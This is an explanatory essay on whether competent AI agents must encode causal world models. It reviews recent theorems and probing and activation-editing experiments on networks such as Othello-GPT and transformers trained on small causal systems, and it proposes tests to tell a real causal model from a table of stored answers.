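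In an experiment in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. Good average performance was therefore enough to recover an approximate model, at least in this small environment.

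The recovered probabilities describe interventions, since they give the results of the agent's own actions. But they usually don't determine how the variables within a single state affect one another. If each state records a temperature and a pressure, the same probabilities will generally fit both a model in which temperature affects pressure and one in which pressure affects temperature. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

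The answers to counterfactual questions cannot always be recovered either. Nayebi (2026) proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even exact transition probabilities do not in general determine them, just as the results of the randomised trial in which half of each group survives could not.

### Weaker agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below a half. If δ were a half, an agent could toss a coin for its first step every time, so its behaviour would reveal nothing.

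Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. In the door example, we can ask the agent to choose between getting one opening in a single press and several failures in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3, three failures in a row are more likely than one opening (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), but four are less likely (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). So if an optimal agent prefers three failures to one opening but one opening to four failures, the door must open between about 28% and 32% of the time. With such questions, the error shrinks roughly as log n / n instead of 1/√n.

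Nayebi relaxed the assumption in another way, by requiring low regret only on average over a set of test goals. This is closer to what an experiment can measure.

The two appear to disagree about agents that cannot see the state of their environment. Cifuentes's theorem recovers the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent, a result Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". The theorem holds because the goals refer to the hidden states. The agent's first step reveals all its knowledge of the environment. After that, it can do no better than move at random, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing how the hidden states work.

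Nayebi's goals refer to observations, and low regret on them implies that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions, if the goals test the difference. Nayebi stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. Low regret on these goals also does not in general reveal the hidden transition probabilities.

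In all these theorems, the agent is told which intervention or goal applies, whereas the 2019 networks had to find out how each new system worked. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a similar position in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and no good policy can avoid that state, then a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between the two environments.

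This is much weaker than recovering a causal model, because environments with different causal graphs may have the same best actions. To recover an environment's dynamics from the agent's memory, Yamin and colleagues had to assume that the memory contains enough information to predict the results of a wide range of additional test goals. A network that stored only four readings, as the 2019 networks may have done, would have different memories for different systems and so could satisfy the first result.

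### A table would satisfy the theorem

The 2024 theorem treats a policy as a list of decisions, one for each intervention and observation, and shows that the whole list contains the same information as a causal model. It does not cover how the agent produces the list. In the guessing example, a table could record "guess 1" for every weight below 0.375 and "guess 0" for every weight above it. As with the earlier table of outcomes, we could work out the 0.8 from this table, although it contains neither that number nor an arrow from X to Y.

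One reply is that the table would be impossibly large. With ten on/off variables, a local intervention can leave each variable alone, switch it on, switch it off or swap its value. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, local interventions. Mixing them in pairs, with weights in steps of 0.01, gives about 54 trillion rows. The ten-variable causal model considered earlier needed at most 40 probabilities.

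But a much smaller table would be enough if the agent observes nothing and has two options. The agent can store how much better the first option is than the second under each unmixed intervention, then take the weighted average of these numbers for a mixture. This requires only about a million numbers, which a modern network could hold, and uses no causal graph. With 30 variables, even the smaller table would need about 10¹⁸ numbers. The argument from size therefore supports a more compact method in large systems, but it does not show that this method is a causal model.

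Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about the 2024 theorem, which leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally at all.

### Competence that nobody can fully test

Ten well-chosen questions are enough to locate a flip point to within a thousandth, but the number of flip points grows quickly with the number of variables. To recover the graph, Richens and Everitt's proof takes each variable in turn and sets all the others to every combination of values. Ten on/off variables give 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 cases, and 30 variables give about 16 billion.

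Good answers to those questions also would not establish low regret under untested interventions. The proofs assume that an investigator can ask the agent unlimited questions and get exact answers. *Math for AI safety* lists recovering causal models from behaviour as an open problem.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether agents as competent as the 2025 theorem requires can exist. They consider agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is suboptimal and does not choose at random, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. We should therefore not expect one failure rate to hold for goals of every depth. This does not refute the theorem, which assumes competence only up to a fixed depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals.

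Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For the door, with n = 20 and δ = 0.05, their limit on the error is about 0.04, compared with about 0.15 from the 2025 formula. However, their published algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's behaviour against it, so it suits a tester who already knows how the environment works and wants to find out which parts the agent has learned.

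The investigator also has to know the agent's utility function. Suppose that a correct guess of 1 earns twice the reward of a correct guess of 0. The agent will then guess 1 until the probability of Y being 1 falls to a third, so a flip at 0.375 implies an original probability of 0.53 instead of the 0.8 implied by equal rewards. An investigator who saw only the flip could not tell the two cases apart. A tester can fix the rewards in a small laboratory task, but it is much less clear what utility function a language model has.

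Flip points can be useful even without a guarantee that the agent is competent. If the agent's goal is to guess correctly but its guess under do(X=1) flips at a weight of 0.6, the implied probability is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25. No causal model fits this, so it counts against recoverability. If the flip points are consistent with one another, they yield a causal model of what the agent appears to believe, which may still be wrong about the real system. Richens and colleagues show that their 2025 method returns such a model if the agent acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs.

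### Robust control and understanding

Whether training can produce an agent that meets the theorem's conditions is a separate question. Richens and Everitt describe a network that learns to predict a label from features. It might, for example, predict a disease from a symptom that the disease causes. The network must adjust its predictions in one way if a new drug suppresses the symptom and in another if the disease becomes more common. To adjust correctly in all such cases, it must have learned that the disease causes the symptom, but the training records fit either causal direction equally well. Without further assumptions, no amount of training on those records can produce the required agent. Records of the symptom alone, from places where somebody has changed how common the disease is, could in principle reveal the direction.

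Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but they acknowledge that the incentive does not ensure that the agent will learn one.

They also conclude more broadly that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that could do the same must have learned this too.

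The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often cited for a similar conclusion, but it allows a controller that does the same thing in every situation. The new theorem rules out such a controller by requiring that the best policy depend on the environment. It also gives engineers reason to hope that they could extract a readable causal model from a controller whose workings nobody understands.

The objection is that the theorem establishes understanding only in the sense of having the causal information. The million-number table has that information, but if one causal link broke, it would be as hard to update as the earlier table of outcomes. The theorem applies equally to such a table and to a causal model, as long as both give good answers for the interventions on its list. It does show that no agent can handle all those interventions without the causal information. This is a substantial result,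 because one might have expected a well-chosen set of correlations to be enough.

To tell the table from the causal model, researchers have to make changes inside the agent and watch how it responds, as they have done with networks trained on board games. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because expecting consistent responses to such changes comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model. Researchers can avoid this by measuring whether the responses are consistent instead of assuming it. Changing one entry in the table would alter only the answers that use that entry, and not the other answers that depend on the same causal link.

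## Looking for a causal model inside the network

A small example shows how editing a network could distinguish a causal model from a table of stored answers. In the example system, V3 copies V2, V4 copies V3, V1 affects nothing, and all the noise averages zero. Suppose we find the part of a network that seems to represent the missing link from V1 to V2, and change it to what it would be if V2 copied V1.

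| Question | Before the edit | After it, if the network uses a causal model | After it, if we changed one entry in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 if somebody sets V1 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| V3 if somebody sets V1 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| V4 if somebody sets V1 to 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| V3 if somebody sets V1 to 2 and V2 to −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In a causal model the new link carries through to V3 and V4, except where somebody has set V2 from outside. A test for this has five steps:

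1. Write down a candidate causal model and list its links.
2. Train a probe for each link, using many systems whose causal models are known.
3. Test the probes on other systems, and compare them with controls such as the same probes on an untrained network.
4. During a run, edit the activations until a probe reads a different link.
5. Check that the answers change as the altered causal model predicts, that the other answers stay the same, and that random edits of the same size do not have this effect.

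### A board game as the starting point

The method comes from work on Othello, a game in which each move flips the opposing discs trapped between the new disc and another of the same colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the design behind most language models, which processes a sequence through a stack of layers. It received only the list of squares played, not the board, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% when the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not simply memorised games.

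Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. Always guessing "empty" is wrong for about half the squares, so the probes on the untrained network also did far better than guessing. Beating guesswork doesn't show that a network has learned anything, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

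The researchers edited the network's activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. It fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce, which the network cannot have memorised. The edits had to cover several layers, because later layers otherwise used unedited information to restore the original disc.

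These probes were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, misread at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that these linear probes failed because researchers had trained them to identify discs as black or white, while the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were right for up to 99.6% of squares, and adding the matching vector to the activations worked as well as the earlier edits. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board representations in seven language models trained on the game.

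A board position is a state of the world, but a causal model must also determine how an intervention would change that state. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model only in terms of states and leave the effects of actions to future work. They also require that an equally simple probe be unable to read the same quantity directly from the network's input, a requirement that matters for any probe.

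### Causal models of four variables

Butkus and Kriegeskorte applied the method to causal models. Each of their systems has four variables, which follow the rule

V_j = w_jj + Σ w_ij V_i + noise

where the sum runs over the lower-numbered variables. The six possible arrows and four constants can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 causal models. (This is also the number of graphs in the 2019 task.) Each model has a four-letter name, such as ARTQ.

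A 12-layer transformer learned to predict two kinds of string in a made-up language. A data string gives a causal model's name, up to two interventions, and the resulting noisy values. An inference string works through a counterfactual question. In one example, V2 was −0.3 in model CIFV, and the question is what the values would have been if V1 had been set to −2. The string then gives the mean and standard deviation of each variable, including a mean of 0.7 for V2. For 1,000 randomly chosen models, the network saw only data strings, about 3,000 per model during training.

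On counterfactual questions about those 1,000 models, the average error in the predicted mean was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that gives the same answer to every question. On the other models the error was 0.017. The baseline is weak, but the network's errors are so small that a better baseline would hardly change the conclusion. The answers have one decimal place, so an average error of 0.016 is what we would see if about one answer in six were off by 0.1. A network that treated "set" as "seen" would make much larger errors.

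Memorised answers cannot explain this result. The network must have learned something about each of the 1,000 models from that model's data strings, and stored it in a form that a general method for counterfactual questions could use. The result also supports recoverability, because someone could vary the interventions in the questions and work out all ten weights from the answers. However, the test only asked a new kind of question about systems the network had already been trained on. The network can take in an unfamiliar causal model only through further training on that model's name.

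### What the probes read

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained linear probes on the activations at the last letter of the name, using 57,049 models, and tested them on 1,000 others. All 1,000 had inference strings in the network's training data, so the probes were never tested on the models without them, which are the ones that make the behavioural result interesting. The table gives the share of correct readings for each arrow, where chance is 0.33.

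| Layer | V1→V2 | V1→V3 | V1→V4 | V2→V3 | V2→V4 | V3→V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The readings start at chance, so a linear probe cannot recover the arrows from the letters alone, and the information must come from what the network learned in training. This result takes the place of a control on an untrained network, which Butkus and Kriegeskorte do not report.

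But the probes' readings are much less accurate than the network's answers. If errors for different arrows were independent, the layer 9 probes would get all six arrows right in only about 10% of models, while the network answers almost perfectly, so it must hold more information about the arrows than these probes can read. The rest could be in a non-linear form or at other positions in the string, or the network may store different quantities from the ones the probes were trained on, as Othello-GPT did.

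The readings of the four constants point to the last possibility. At layer 7 the probes were right 100% of the time for V1's constant, 70% for V2's, 56% for V3's and 50% for V4's. These are close to the scores we would expect if the network stored each variable's average in the undisturbed system instead of its constant. V1's average is the same as its constant. V2's average is its constant plus the product of V1's constant and the weight of the arrow from V1 to V2, and guessing V2's constant from the sign of that average is right in 19 of 27 cases, or 70%. The same calculation gives 58% for V3 and 52% for V4, both within the margin of error of the published figures.

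This is an inference from the accuracies, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte did not train a probe on the averages. It matters because an average is an outcome, which a table of results would contain, whereas a constant is part of the causal model. Averages alone would not explain why the probes can also recover the arrows, so the network may hold both averages and parts of the causal model.

### The published edit

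The edit concerned a question about ARTQ in which V1 was observed at −0.8 and V4 at −0.3, and V3 was then set to 0.9. ARTQ has no arrow from V1 to V2. Butkus and Kriegeskorte adjusted the activations in layer 3, in up to 30 small steps, until the probe read this arrow as present with a weight of 1. The network's answers then matched those of a causal model with the arrow added.

The answers for V1 and V3 could not have changed under either model, because V1 has no causes and had been observed, and V3 had been set. They are useful as controls, but only the answers for V2 and V4 test whether the new arrow had the effect it should.

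The choice of layer 3 is also odd, because the probe for this arrow was right only 40% of the time there, against 33% by chance and 76% at layers 7 and 9. Editing early may help because a change made before the network has assembled its representation leaves later layers with less unedited information to restore. But a probe that is usually wrong gives little assurance that the edit changed the network's representation of that arrow rather than something else that affects V2.

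One successful example cannot settle this, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte report no success rate and no random edits for comparison. The Othello result is based on 2,000 cases. In a similar test, researchers would add, remove and reverse each arrow in many models at several layers, and count how often all four answers are correct.

Even a perfect score would apply only to tiny linear systems whose arrows always run from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables. The training text described interventions for every system and gave exact counterfactual answers for 58,049 of them, about 174 million worked answers in total. The work refutes the claim that a network trained only to predict must remain at the level of association, but it does not show that a network would learn counterfactual reasoning from text that contains no worked counterfactuals.

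### Copying activations from one run to another

Editing activations until a probe's output changes can push them to values that never occur naturally. An interchange intervention avoids this by copying part of the activations from one run of the network into another. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the network is given two pairs of items and must determine whether both pairs are equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. One proposed algorithm first checks whether the items in each pair are equal, then compares the two results.

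Suppose the network runs on A, A, B, C. The answer is no, because only the first pair is equal. The answer is also no on D, E, F, F, because only the second pair is equal. Researchers then copy whatever represents whether the first pair is equal from the second run into the first. With this change, the algorithm would treat both pairs as unequal and answer yes. If the network also switches to yes, even though it answered no on both inputs, that is evidence that it computes the intermediate result and uses it. Researchers repeat this over many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

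An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables corresponds to an intervention on the network's activations with the same effect. The variables may be spread over many activations, so researchers usually train a mapping that separates the variables, swap one of the separated parts, and map the result back to activations.

In the experiment by Butkus and Kriegeskorte, a tester could find the named model that differs from ARTQ only in having an arrow from V1 to V2. The tester could then take the part of the network's activations that represents this arrow when the network is given that model's name, and copy it into a run on ARTQ. Copying all the activations at the name would prove little, since the network would then be predicting results for the other model.

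A match between the algorithm and the network may come from the mapping rather than from the network. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any algorithm perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every output, each layer has some setting that produces it. A sufficiently complex mapping can then recover the whole input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that produce this answer.

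This also happened in an experiment where language models had to name the recipient in a sentence about two people, one of whom gives something to the other. With a complex mapping, models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of swaps, though they could not do the task. With linear mappings, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Even so, a match is weak evidence of a causal model unless the researcher limits the mapping's complexity in advance and runs the same test on an untrained network. Linear probes, like those of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, limit the complexity but miss whatever the network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex the mapping should be.

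### Reading without using, and using without showing

A probe may also detect information that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) studied TabPFN v2, a successor to the purely predictive network for tables of data, and found that from the fourth layer on, the strength of the network's attention to a column reliably indicates whether that column directly causes the outcome. But direct causes are usually good predictors, so we would expect a network that relies on correlation to attend to them too.

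Measuring how much the output depends on each input has a similar weakness. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) recovered causal graphs from transformers that forecast several quantities over time, by measuring how sensitive each forecast was to each past value. This works because effects come after their causes, so past values cannot be effects of the value being forecast. The method also assumes that no variable affects another within a single time step. Their theorem holds for any model that forecasts accurately enough, so we learn little from the result about what is inside a transformer.

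Without a time order, the same training can teach a network to predict a variable from its effects. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) built systems in which each value could randomly flip sign. A variable's effects then show whether it flipped, so a network that sees them first can lower its training error by using them along with the variable's causes. An edit would correctly show that the prediction depends on these effects, but it would be a mistake to draw causal arrows from them to the predicted variable.

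The opposite error is to miss something the network does use. If two parts of a network both store the arrow from V1 to V2, and either is enough to produce the answer, editing either one alone will not change the answer, and a researcher might conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) identifies this as a general problem with methods that change one component and watch the output. It adds that one part of a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output.

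Editing several parts together helps when a network has backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network may also use more than one method. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Editing its representation of the board in those positions still changed its moves as expected, so it apparently uses both the board and a simpler rule. A network could combine a causal model with stored answers in the same way.

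Some researchers think the field relies too heavily on edits. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a small bracket-checking task and found that they could predict how a network would behave on unfamiliar inputs just by observing its attention.

### Good orbits and bad forces

Another approach is to give the network a new task that should be easy for anything with the right model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which is a simple function of masses and distance.

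The force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fit the predictions and found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine involving a planet's mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

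The difference between orbits and forces resembles the difference between observing and intervening. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's path by fitting an ellipse, and for an undisturbed planet this works as well as Newton's law. But we need Newton's law to predict what would happen if somebody doubled the mass of the sun.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello networks. When they trained a network further to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one. On new tasks, these networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves. This is compatible with the successful edits, which show that a representation of the board affects the predicted moves, because a network can use such a representation for the task it was trained on without relying on it when it learns another.

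In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure on orbits to details of the network's design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not have computed forces. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. With a long record of past positions, their transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. The 2025 result therefore shows that excellent predictions do not guarantee the right model, but it does not show that transformers are unable to learn one.

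### What a transformer could do and what training produces

Mathematical constructions can show that a transformer can run a causal algorithm. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it exactly performs one step of a standard method for finding causal graphs. For graphs of up to 16 variables, each step takes 16 layers, and repeating these layers reproduces the whole search, including the method's mistakes. Ordinary attention models that they trained on the same task did not reliably learn it. Whether training could find weights like theirs is an open question, so the construction is not evidence about what any trained network does.

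Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, did train their networks. Each prompt contained examples of a rule y = βx + u, where β was the same throughout and u was noise specific to each case. The network then had to predict what y would have been in one of those cases if x had been different. Suppose β is 2, x was 3 and y was 7. The noise must have been 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A transformer came close to the best possible error, and three kinds of recurrent network also succeeded, including the kind used in 2019.

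Miller and colleagues prove that such questions reduce to transforming the observed values. Here the network can add β times the change in x to the old y, which gives 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 without working out the noise. Correct answers therefore do not show that it follows the textbook steps. To find out which parts of the transformer mattered, Miller and colleagues removed some and retrained it. Without attention, it did no better than a predictor that ignores the prompt. This is unsurprising because a transformer can move information between positions only through attention. Experiments like this can show which parts a network needs, but not what those parts represent.

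### How one could inspect the 2019 agents

The 2019 agents are small enough to test thoroughly. Just before the quiz, all the information an agent has stored about a system is in the activations carried over from the four information steps, which in this type of network are two sets of 192 numbers. Only one step remains, so no later layers can restore what an edit has changed.

Probes alone would not be enough. The arrows among the visible variables and the average readings determine each other, so a flexible probe could find either in a network that stored only the other. Linear probes might give a hint, as they did for the constants in the four-variable models, if they recovered total effects better than direct ones. An untrained network of the same type would be an essential control, because it also retains traces of its recent inputs.

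Editing the network's activations could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose X3 = X2 and X4 = −X3, while X1 and X5 are unconnected to anything. If the quiz sets X2 to −5, X3 will average −5, X4 will average 5 and X5 will average 0, so the best choice is X4. Before the quiz, we edit the activations so that the probe for the arrow from X3 to X4 reads 1 instead of −1.

If the agent uses a causal graph, it should now expect X4 to be −5 and pick X5. If it instead remembers readings and reverses their signs, the edit will mainly have changed what it stored when it set X3. Its reading from when it set X2 will be intact, so it should still pick X4. When the quiz sets X3 instead, both kinds of agent should stop picking X4, which would confirm that the edit worked.

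Recent studies of other networks suggest suitable controls. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) replaced a transformer's internal estimate of another agent's state with one from a different sequence. It then compared the new predictions with those that Bayes' rule gives for the replaced estimate, and with the results of an edit that should do nothing and of an unrelated sequence. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), which deals with recurrent networks, also compares each edit with random edits and with edits aimed at the wrong target. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), edits changed a language model's predictions even for links that had never appeared in its prompt, which is harder to explain by stored examples. (Those links recorded which words could follow which, not what causes what.)

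A tester would need to repeat this on all eight trained copies of a network, because copies with equal scores could still have learned different methods.
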